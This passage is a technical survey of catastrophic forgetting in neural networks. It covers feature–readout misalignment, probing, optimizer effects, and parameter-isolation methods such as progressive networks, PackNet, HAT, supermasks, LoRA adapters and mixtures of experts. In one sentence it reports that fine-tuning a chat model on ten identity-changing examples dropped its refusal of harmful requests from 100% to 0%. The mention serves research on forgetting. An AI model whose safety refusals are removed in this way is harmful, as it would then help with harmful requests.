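Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, built a small linear model of this idea. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a curve or the colour yellow, and the model represents feature *i* by a vector *φ* with the subscript *i*. The activity of the layer is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by *f*, the strength with which its feature is present. A readout is another vector, *w*, and the model's answer is the dot product of *w* with the activity. Training on a new task changes both:

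$$\Delta\phi_i=-\,\eta\,e_i\,w,\qquad \Delta w=-\,\eta\sum_i e_i\,\phi_i,\qquad e_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)\,f_i\big]$$

Here *e* is the model's average error on the new task, weighted by how active the feature is. Training moves the features along the direction of the readout and the readout along the directions of the features, pulling each towards the other. Masip and colleagues call this symmetric co-adaptation.

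The simplest case has one feature, present at strength 1 in every input. The network stores one number for the feature and one for the readout, and its answer is their product. After training on task A, both numbers are 1, which gives the correct answer of 1. Task B has the same correct answer but uses a new readout, which starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step raises the new readout to 0.5 but does not change the feature, because the feature's update is proportional to the readout. The second step raises the readout to 0.75 and the feature to 1.125. Training ends with the readout at about 0.84 and the feature at about 1.19, which multiply to 1. Task A's readout is still 1, so the larger feature raises task A's answer to 1.19. Lowering task A's readout to 0.84 would correct it.

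This is readout misalignment, in which the information is intact but the old readout no longer extracts it correctly. Information can also become harder for any readout to extract. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The feature vectors cannot then all be at right angles, so a readout for one picks up some of the others as noise. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity:

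$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the feature has a dimension to itself. With just two features, the formula gives these values for the first:

| Angle between the features | Length of the first | Length of the second | Capacity of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

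A feature loses capacity if its vector turns towards another feature's vector. It also loses capacity if the two overlap and its own vector becomes shorter, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Later layers cannot recover lost capacity, but retraining a misaligned readout can restore performance. Lost capacity and misalignment are less distinct in a crowded layer, because the old readout may have depended on a particular arrangement of overlapping features that cancelled one another's noise.

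Under the update equations, forgetting is least when task B never activates the features of task A, because *e* is then zero for those features and they do not change. Modular designs try to create this separation. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, weakens the protection because unused features fade and nothing in the new task restores them. Under the same equations, forgetting is worst when both tasks activate the same features, the new readout relies on them heavily, and the tasks associate them with opposite answers.

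In simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions, tasks with separate features caused almost no forgetting. When tasks shared all their features, forgetting, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (total), was 0.33 if the features had opposite meanings and 0.21 if they had the same meaning. It was highest, at 0.36, for features that were active in the new task but irrelevant to it. Masip and colleagues suggest that nothing in training then maintains them. Retraining the readouts reduced forgetting to nearly zero for features with the same meaning, because that forgetting had come from a change in scale, as in the one-feature example. For features with opposite meanings, 0.16 remained even though the features had gained capacity, because training had rearranged them so that the old task was harder to read out.

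Adding readouts per task increased forgetting because it left fewer directions in which an old feature could change without affecting any of them. Adding layers also increased forgetting, because each feature in a deep network depends on several weight matrices, and a change to any of them can alter it. In deep networks, some forgetting occurred even when tasks had separate features, mainly because the feature vectors grew and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. Keeping features separate is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the tasks still share the later weights that process them.

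These simulations changed one factor at a time, so they show causes, but only within a linear model. Masip and colleagues also studied a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. It learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes as five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer for each task. They looked for features with a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one set of features shared by several saved copies of a model and can show how each feature's vector changes from one task to the next. The features most important to a task grew while the model was learning it and shrank during later tasks, but their overlap hardly changed.

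That pattern is a correlation, so they tested whether misalignment caused the lost accuracy. For each old task, they built a new readout from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had kept their capacity, this should have restored the accuracy. It did for the first task but helped only marginally with the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. When all the tasks shared one output layer, overlap appeared to matter more. They call these results preliminary. A crosscoder finds features only approximately, and a new readout may fail because it is poorly constructed, even if the information is still there.

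### Information that is lost and information that is only misread

One way to get a better readout is to train it on the old data. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured forgetting with linear probes, the kind of classifier that Ramasesh and colleagues had trained on internal activity. They point out that if new training only shuffled the order of the units in the last hidden layer, every old answer could be wrong even though no information had been lost.

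When they repeated the Ramasesh experiment, one network lost about 21 points of accuracy on the first task, but a probe lost only 6. The difference was larger after ten tasks with ten classes each, from a dataset called CIFAR-100:

| Network | Task 1, just after learning | Task 1, after ten tasks | Probe on task 1, after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
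| Standard, with replay of 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Widening the network made no difference to ordinary accuracy, as in earlier experiments, but the wider network kept more usable information as measured by the probe. Replay raised accuracy by 40 points but the probe's result by only 11, so much of its benefit seems to come from keeping the output layer matched to the features.

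A high probe score shows that a better readout exists, but it gives only an upper estimate of how much of the original learning survived. The probe is trained on the old images and can use features that the network acquired from later tasks. With a different training loss, which pulls images of the same class together, the probe's accuracy on the first task even rose during later tasks.

A language model's performance can collapse after so little training that it seems unlikely its knowledge was erased. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, on ten examples designed to change its identity. After ten passes through these examples, its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers thought it implausible that ten examples had erased training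 on about 100,000 safety examples. Brief training on a few old examples can restore performance in such cases, and they attribute the loss to the model no longer applying its knowledge to the task.

Fast relearning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if a model without the earlier training would have learned more slowly. Hetherington and Seidenberg checked this with the unfamiliar threes. A better test would be to restore the old performance without using any old examples.

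Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases in which this happened by itself. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies until it could recall every fact in them, such as each person's home town. The possible answers were split into two halves, with group A's answers drawn from the first half and group B's from the second. The model then learned about new people whose answers all came from the second half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing first.

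Their explanation starts from the fact that all questions about home towns look alike, so the activity they produce has a common part. At first the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. Every new fact then pushes the activity towards the second half, and the push carries over to the old facts. In a simplified model, the activity *h* for an old fact changes at the rate

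$$\frac{dh}{dt}\approx-\,\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where *α* is how much the questions have in common and *δ* with a bar is the slope of the loss with respect to the activity, averaged over the new facts. Neither depends on which old fact it is. All the old facts shift together, so the differences between them survive, but the readout now favours answers from the wrong half.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales the activity to a fixed size. When a large shift is common to all the facts, rescaling shrinks the part of the activity that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, while the model's predictions about individual new people are wrong, but once it has learned them the shift makes its predictions worse and training reverses it. Changes specific to each fact continue to accumulate and cause the slow decline.

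To test this, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in group A's output scores, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on new facts. From the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix between the model's input and output layers, they removed the single strongest direction. This largely undid the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit used no old examples, so it could not have retaught the old facts. It also made the model worse at the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one.

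When the facts were about invented people, the pretrained model's recall of old facts also recovered during training. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of the old facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differed in other ways too. Even so, the results are strong causal evidence that forgetting can consist largely of a mismatch between features and readout.

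### Drift in the output layer

A readout can also drift while the features it uses barely change. In the freezing experiments by Han and colleagues, much of the forgetting caused by Korean text came from such drift in the output weights of rare tokens. Two controls strengthen the causal claim. Freezing input weights with similarly small gradients changed forgetting by less than 2%. Freezing an equal number of weights in the middle layers, starting with those with the smallest gradients, reduced it by at most 12%.

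Adam enlarges the steady downward push on absent tokens because it changes each weight by

$$-\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and √*v* is their typical size. For consistent gradients, the two nearly cancel. The constant *ε* (epsilon) limits this effect, but its usual value of 0.00000001 is too small to do much. A weight with a typical gradient of 0.00000005 still moves by 83% of a full step. If *ε* is 0.0001, it moves by 0.05% of one, while a weight with a typical gradient of 0.0002 still moves by two-thirds.

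Han and colleagues raised *ε* to 0.0001 for the output layer only. In seven settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting caused by Korean text. It did so without reducing what the models learned, except in the 410-million-parameter model, whose results varied widely between runs. An eighth, smaller model benefited only at lower learning rates, because its performance collapsed at its usual rate.

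The output layer also matters in LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to frozen weight matrices and normally leaves the output layer unchanged. When Han and colleagues also trained one model's output layer, the model's loss on old text rose by 2.82 instead of 0.12. Raising *ε* for that layer removed 91% of this damage.

The output weights of the absent tokens had drifted mostly in one shared direction, but subtracting all or part of that drift afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of their movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Han and colleagues infer that the remaining changes had been compensating for the drift. Palit and colleagues did make a successful edit, but they edited the layers between input and output and tested recall of facts, whereas Han and colleagues edited the output weights and measured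 the loss on ordinary text.

The compensation looks like co-adaptation during the new training. The mutual adjustment limited the damage here, so it does not show that co-adaptation causes forgetting. But the adjustment also made the damage hard to repair, because neither change could be removed safely without the other.

The same dependence complicates the freezing experiments. Freezing a group of weights shows how much less the model would have forgotten if that group had not changed, but it also alters how the other groups learn. The shares of forgetting attributed to different groups can therefore add up to more than 100%. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model on Korean instructions, freezing the attention weights removed 43% of the forgetting and raising *ε* in the output layer removed 30%, but freezing the whole output layer removed none. They suggest that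 freezing the whole layer also prevented the frequent tokens' weights from making useful corrections.

With English instructions in the same format, raising *ε* in the output layer removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean ones. When the text is familiar, few output weights are pushed only downward. The location of the damage thus depends more on the data than on the type of training. Raising *ε* in the middle layers removed 36% of the forgetting in one model without reducing new learning, and 33% in another while reducing new learning by 7%. By contrast, holding the output weights of absent tokens still barely reduces new learning, because those tokens don't appear in the new text.

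## Giving each task its own parameters

An update for a new task cannot damage an old one if it doesn't change the parameters that the old task uses. The switched weight in the two-weight model worked this way, as do several designs for full-sized networks. These designs range from a separate network for each task to a single set of fixed weights that every task uses differently.

### A new network for each task

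Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network, which they call a column, on the first task and then froze it. For each later task they added a new column with random weights. A layer in the new column receives activity from the layer below it in its own column and in every earlier column. In the third column, for example, a layer computes

$$h_i^{(3)}=f\big(U_1\,h_{i-1}^{(1)}+U_2\,h_{i-1}^{(2)}+W\,h_{i-1}^{(3)}\big)$$

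Here *h* is the activity of a layer, with the layer number as a subscript and the column number as a superscript. *U*₁ and *U*₂ contain the weights of the lateral connections from the first two columns, *W* contains the weights within the third, and *f* is the nonlinear function. Training on the third task changes only the third column's *W*, *U*₁ and *U*₂. The lateral connections run only from older columns to newer ones, so the new column can use old features without altering them. When the network is used, a task label selects a column, and the network computes that column and all earlier ones.

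Rusu and colleagues trained columns on up to three Atari games, then a final column on one of 12 others. They compared its average score during training with that of a network that learned the game from scratch. With four columns, the score averaged 141% of the from-scratch score, compared with 133% for ordinary fine-tuning of a network that had learned one earlier game. With two columns, it averaged 132%, so a single old column gave no advantage over fine-tuning. Using a frozen column of random weights gave only 96%, which suggests the benefit came from learned features rather than extra size. In a set of 3D mazes, two columns averaged 491% against 235% for fine-tuning, but the medians were 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of the difference. Progressive networks also preserve what was learned on earlier games, which fine-tuning overwrites.

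The cost is size. *T* tasks make *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs of columns, and each pair needs its own lateral connections. If all columns have the same width, the lateral weights between two columns at a given layer are as numerous as one column's own weights there. Counting each such group as one block gives these totals for a layer above the first:

| Tasks | Blocks inside columns | Lateral blocks | Size relative to separate networks |
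|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 50.5 times |

Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used a smaller share of its capacity, and suggested that pruning could limit the growth.

### Dividing one network among the tasks

Pruning removes the weights that a trained network can best do without. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used it to make room for new tasks in a network of fixed size. They began with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero. They retrained the remaining weights on ImageNet to recover most of the lost accuracy, and then froze them. Next, they trained the freed weights on a new task, with the network still using the frozen ones. They then pruned, retrained and froze the new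 task's weights in the same way.

When the network runs a task, a mask switches off every weight that belongs to a later task, which restores the network exactly as it was when training on the chosen task ended. Each task uses all the weights kept from earlier tasks, so the masks can be stored by recording only which task first used each weight. For four tasks, this takes two bits per weight, compared with 32 bits for the weight itself.

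Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks to the ImageNet network: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flower. The table gives error rates with 75% pruning at every step, averaged over all the orders in which the three tasks can be added.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
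| Cars | 56.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Total storage | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

The first pruning raised the ImageNet error by 2.5 points, and adding the other tasks did not raise it further. Another method, which trains the whole network but penalises changes to its old outputs, ended with an ImageNet error of 39.2%.

PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. If every task keeps half of the weights available to it, 50% of the network is free after one task, 25% after two and about 0.1% after ten. In one experiment, Mallya and Lazebnik pruned half the weights after ImageNet and 75% of each later task's. Of about 134 million weights, this left 67 million free after the first task, 50 million after the second and 37 million after the third. A task's error was higher when it was added later. For cars, it rose from 16.0% as the first added task to 18.3% as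 the second and 19.9% as the third. Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first, but that requires knowing the tasks in advance.

PackNet also requires someone to choose how much to prune. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide how much of the network each task takes. Their method, usually called HAT, masks whole units instead of individual weights. For each task and each hidden unit it learns a number *e*, and it multiplies the unit's output by

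$$a=\sigma(s\,e)$$

where *σ* is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The scale *s* is close to zero at the start of each pass through the data, so every unit is half on, and it rises to about 400 by the end. At that point an *e* of 0.01 gives a value of 0.98 and an *e* of −0.01 gives 0.02. The gradual change lets gradient descent train what ends up as an almost binary choice.

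When a task is finished, HAT records the highest value of *a* that each unit has had in any task so far. During later training, it multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* by

$$1-\min(a_i,\,a_j)$$

If both units scored 0.98, the weight learns at 2% of the normal rate. If the old tasks need unit *i* but not unit *j*, the weight can still change. This doesn't affect the old tasks, because their masks switch unit *j* off and the weight then carries no signal. An extra term in the loss penalises a task for using units that no earlier task has used, which encourages reuse and leaves room for later tasks. As with PackNet, a task label selects the mask at inference.

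Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in ten random orders, giving every method 7.1 million parameters. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 matches guessing:

| Method | Score after eight tasks |
|---|---|
| HAT | −0.06 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.25 |
| Ordinary training | −0.66 |

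Although this score is called a forgetting ratio, progressive networks cannot forget, so their −0.11 must reflect how poorly they learned the tasks initially. Each column is small because the 7.1 million parameters are divided in advance among eight of them. HAT does better mainly because it gives each task as many units as the task needs.

HAT can also run out of units. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods of this kind get drastically worse once a long series of tasks has used up the network's units. It therefore allows small, controlled updates to weights that belong to earlier tasks, which improves results on long sequences but gives up strict protection of the old tasks.

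### Masks over random weights

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, avoided the problem of running out of free weights by never training the weights. Each weight is set randomly to plus or minus a constant chosen for its layer. For each task, training adjusts a score for every connection, and a mask keeps the connections with high scores. A large random network contains so many subnetworks that some perform the task well. Learning a new task cannot damage old ones because the weights never change.

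A program can regenerate the random weights from their seed, so almost all the storage goes to the masks. Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each and gave the network the task label. The masks reached 89.6% accuracy with 195 MB of storage, while separately trained networks reached 92.6% with 10,223 MB. Sparser masks reduced the storage to 66 MB and the accuracy to 86.4%. Because the shared weights are random, they transfer no knowledge between tasks, but starting a new mask from the average of the earlier ones improved accuracy in a smaller experiment.

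Wortsman and colleagues also found a way to guess the task when its label is missing. They run the network with an equal blend of all the masks and measure the entropy of its output, which is low when the network strongly favours one answer. They then calculate which mask would lower the entropy fastest if its share in the blend grew, on the assumption that the right mask gives confident answers. One calculation on a single image was often enough to pick the right mask out of 2,500. In that experiment, each task was digit recognition with the pixels in a different random order, so the tasks were equally hard and had very little in common. To tell apart digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, the method needed 128 images from the same task. Wortsman and colleagues report that it fails on harder and more varied problems, when a wrong mask gives overconfident answers.

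Masks also depend on plenty of spare connections in the network. In *Efficient Rehearsal Free Zero Forgetting Continual Learning Using Adaptive Weight Modulation*, Sverdlov and Ullman (2023) report that binary masks perform almost as well as possible in large image networks but fall far short in MobileNet, a compact network for small devices. For compact networks, they instead multiply the frozen weights by a coarse grid of learned factors, with a separate grid for each task.

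### LoRA

Most developers who want separate parameters for each task in a language model now use LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheaper way to fine-tune. It freezes the pretrained weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$y=Wx+BAx$$

*A* reduces the input *x* to a short list of *r* numbers, and *B* expands that list to the size of the output. The length *r* is the rank of the addition. One matrix starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. A set of these additions for a whole model is called an adapter.

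A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has two parts of 16 × 4,096 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the matrix's size. It would take 128 such adapters to equal the size of the matrix. LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of up to 10,000.

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, so in that sense LoRA cannot cause forgetting. But people usually leave the adapter on for every input, and the model can then lose general abilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues measured this loss in Llama-2-7B (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024). They trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, then tested it on programming problems and on three benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. After full fine-tuning, the model solved 26.3% of the programming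 problems and scored 54.5% on the general tests. With a rank-256 adapter instead, it solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%.

The results in mathematics were less favourable to LoRA. After similar training on mathematical web pages, the rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning scored almost the same on the general tests (61.6% and 61.3%), but full fine-tuning had learned much more. Its best score on school mathematics problems was 29.3%, compared with 20.3% for the adapter. When the training data consisted of questions and answers, high-rank adapters came close to full fine-tuning or matched it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns less because of its low rank. They found that the changes full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those in a typical adapter.

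*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, which suggests that learning less is not the only reason it forgets less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier and finds that forgetting increases with the size of the adapter relative to the pretrained weights. This fits the results of *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), in which ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on the original material and a penalty on changes to the weights recovered about 4 percentage points.

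### One adapter for every task, or one for each

Training a new adapter for each task and loading the right one gives the same isolation as progressive networks. That isolation is lost if a developer keeps training the same adapter on one task after another, because the adapter is then a small monolithic network attached to a frozen one, and each new task changes the parameters that store the previous one.

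*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) shows the difference with a model that handles both text and images. When the researchers trained an adapter on an image style, starting from the base model, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 13.71 to 13.78. They then repeated the image training, starting from an adapter that had already learned Welsh or medical text. The model learned the image style as well as before, but its perplexity on the earlier text became hundreds or thousands of times higher than the base model's.

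A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but does not prevent it. *GAIN* (2026) used LoRA to train Mistral-7B, an open language model, on eight kinds of text in turn. Perplexity on the first kind fell by 31% while the model trained on it, but ended 44% above the original model's. By the end, the model was between 19% and 58% worse on each of the first seven kinds than before any fine-tuning. In another test, a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting with a single kind of text still caused an average of 10% after eight.

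*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA as BERT, an older language model, learns a series of text classification tasks. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6. But full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, so it must have learned the tasks much better to begin with.

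### Keeping adapters out of one another's way

Separate adapters require a task label at use, and a user's question seldom comes with one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, tried to do without it by adding all the adapters together. Their method, O-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task while the earlier ones stay frozen, and adds a penalty to the loss for task *t*:

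$$\lambda\sum_{i<t}\lVert A_iA_t^{\top}\rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero when every direction in the new *A* is at right angles to every direction in the earlier ones, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At inference, the model applies the sum of all the adapters to every input.

Forgetting can still occur here even though the old adapters are frozen, because the new ones also act on old inputs. Suppose one adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and a later one to (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles, but an old input of (1, 1) activates both adapters, and the second changes the answer. The penalty reduces this interference only to the extent that old inputs lie mainly along the old adapters' directions.

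Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA by training T5-Large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 15 text classification tasks, one after another. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) compares O-LoRA with later methods on the same benchmark. The table combines results from both papers.

| Method | Adapters active at use | Average accuracy after 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on every task | The only one | 1.6% |
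| New adapter for each task | Sum of all | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | Sum of all | 69.6% |
| N-LoRA (2025) | Sum of all | 72.4% |
| Separate adapters, label guessed | Closest match | 76.5% |
| Separate adapters, label given | The right one | 77.5% |
| CoDe-LoRA | Closest match or a shared adapter | 79.1% |

The largest gain comes from no longer training on top of the old adapter. The penalty then adds about 8 points, but O-LoRA remains about 8 points below separate adapters with the right label. Liu and colleagues guess the label by comparing the input with the average of ten training examples from each task, using the unchanged base model to represent them. On these tasks, guessing lowered the score by only about one point. CoDe-LoRA also trains a shared adapter, which it uses when no task is a close match. It beat separate adapters with the right label, though part of that lead may come from an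 extra adjustment to the scores of the possible answers.

O-LoRA's penalty can also reduce useful transfer between related tasks, which benefit from overlapping updates. When Liu and colleagues turned the penalty off, average performance on the next task, measured before training on it, rose from 43.7 to 49.5. They ran this comparison with only one task order and one random seed.

The penalty may have no effect when adapters already interfere little. On a series of image tasks, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) measured 12.9% forgetting with O-LoRA and 13.5% with ordinary LoRA, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average angle between tasks was about 60 degrees with both methods.

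More varied language tasks exposed larger differences. Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, trained T5-Large on 15 tasks that included dialogue, summarisation and question answering. In one of two task orders, the results were as follows:

| Method | Average final performance | Forgetting in points |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on every task | 8.6 | 48.4 |
| O-LoRA | 27.9 | 17.2 |
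| InfLoRA | 39.0 | 8.0 |
| GainLoRA | 46.8 | 2.1 |
| Latent-LoRA | 48.6 | 0.01 |

InfLoRA also confines each task to directions that interfere little with the other tasks, but it still adds all the adapters together. GainLoRA trains a small gate for each task, which sets how strongly its adapter acts on a given input. The gates are also trained in sequence and can forget, so GainLoRA needs a second mechanism to protect them. Latent-LoRA avoids this by choosing adapters without a trained gate. It averages the frozen embeddings of the words in the input and calculates which task's training data the average most resembles. Once the adapters are frozen, performance on old tasks can change only if this calculation gives weight to the wrong adapter.

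The size of the improvement over a single adapter is uncertain because results for that baseline vary widely. On the same 15 classification tasks, Wang and colleagues measured 1.6% for the single adapter, while Rahimi Azghan and colleagues measured 49% in one task order and 30% in another. Both studies used T5-Large, and O-LoRA scored about 71% in the second, close to its original result. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences between them. The detailed comparisons also use a small, older model and short tasks with clear boundaries, so they are only weak evidence about long-term updating of a current large model.

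### What zero forgetting requires

Exact protection of an old task depends first on a correct task label. If PackNet is given the wrong label, it applies the wrong mask, and its answer can be useless even though every weight for the task is intact. Wortsman and colleagues counted an answer as wrong whenever their method guessed the wrong task. O-LoRA needs no task label at inference, but someone must still mark where one task ends and the next begins during training.

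Everything that tasks share must also stay frozen, including numbers that gradient descent does not train. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using running averages of the data. These averages drift towards a new task during training, even if all the weights are frozen. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore froze them after the first task, while Sverdlov and Ullman stored a separate copy for each task. In language models, the base model must likewise stay fixed once adapters have been trained on it. An adapter fits the activity of the model it was trained with, much as the upper layers fitted the lower ones in the experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, so it may stop working if the base model changes.

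The last requirement is room for more parameters. PackNet and HAT have a fixed supply, while progressive networks and separate adapters keep growing. O-LoRA allows finished adapters to be merged into the base weights to save memory at use, but training the next task still requires the earlier *A* matrices for the penalty. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) therefore counts one stored adapter per task. Strict orthogonality also limits the number of adapters, because a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 256 mutually orthogonal rank-16 adapters. Wang and colleagues tested 15 tasks and left open whether their method would work with hundreds.

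## Routing inputs to different experts

A mixture of experts (MoE) selects the parameters for each input inside the network, without the task label that PackNet and separate adapters depend on. A small component called the router chooses which of several parallel sub-networks, called experts, handle each input. The router trains together with the experts, so nobody has to mark where one task ends and the next begins.

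### The original mixture of experts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs et al., 1991) proposed routing inputs to different experts partly to reduce interference. The paper argued that a single network learns slowly and generalises poorly if it has to perform different subtasks on different occasions. If a router (the paper's "gating network") sends each example to one or a few experts, an error on that example changes only the weights of those experts and the router.

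Earlier versions had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. Each expert then had to cancel whatever error the others left, so a change in one expert changed the goal of all the rest, which is a form of co-adaptation. Jacobs and colleagues used a loss that requires each expert to produce the whole answer:

$$L=-\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2}$$

Here *d* is the correct output, *o* with the subscript *i* is the output of expert *i*, and *p* is the probability that the router gives to that expert. The slope of the loss with respect to an expert's output is

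$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}=-\,r_i\,(d-o_i),\qquad r_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_j\rVert^2}}$$

The factor *r* is the expert's responsibility for the example. Responsibilities add up to 1 across the experts, and backpropagation scales every gradient inside an expert by its *r*. An example therefore hardly changes an expert whose responsibility for it is near zero.

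Suppose the correct output is 3, one expert outputs 2, another outputs 0, and the router gives each a probability of one half. The responsibilities are then 0.982 and 0.018. The table compares how strongly three losses push each expert towards a higher output.

| Loss | Push on the expert at 2 | Push on the expert at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the blend | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the experts' squared errors | 1 | 3 |
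| Loss of Jacobs and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Only the last loss leaves the worse expert almost unchanged, so that expert can specialise in other examples. It also shifts the router's probabilities towards the responsibilities. Nowlan and Hinton (1991) report in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that, after training, the router nearly always gives one expert a probability close to 1.

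In the first experiment, Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures to recognise four vowels from two resonant frequencies of the voice. They used recordings of 50 speakers for training and 25 others for testing. Each expert could only divide the inputs with a straight line. The comparison networks had one hidden layer and roughly as many parameters as the mixtures. The researchers stopped training each model when it reached a fixed error.

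| Model | Average passes through the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 4 experts | 1,124 | 90% |
| Mixture of 8 experts | 1,083 | 90% |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 2,209 | 90% |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 2,435 | 90% |

The mixtures of experts learned twice as fast as the single networks but were no more accurate. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Small differences between them then grew, until some experts handled one pair of similar vowels and others handled the other pair. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with almost no chance of being chosen for any input.

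Nowlan and Hinton did find better accuracy on a harder task with ten vowels. The mixture misclassified 15.1% of vowels from speakers outside the training set, compared with 23.3% for a single network. Both studies trained their models on all the vowels together, so they show that experts can reduce interference between parts of a mixed training set, but they did not test whether a mixture retains an old task while learning a new one.

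### The sparse layer in a language model

In a modern MoE language model, a set of experts replaces the single feed-forward layer in many or all of the transformer's layers, and the router makes a separate choice for every token. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. The router has one row of weights for each expert. Multiplying these rows by the token's activity *x* gives a score *h* for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

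$$h=W_r\,x,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores, a set written *S* below, and adds up their outputs in proportion to their probabilities:

$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,\text{expert}_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j}$$

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If *k* is 2, the layer runs the first two experts and weights their outputs by 73% and 27%.

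Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, which attracts still more tokens, while the rest stay undertrained, as most of the vowel experts did. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss:

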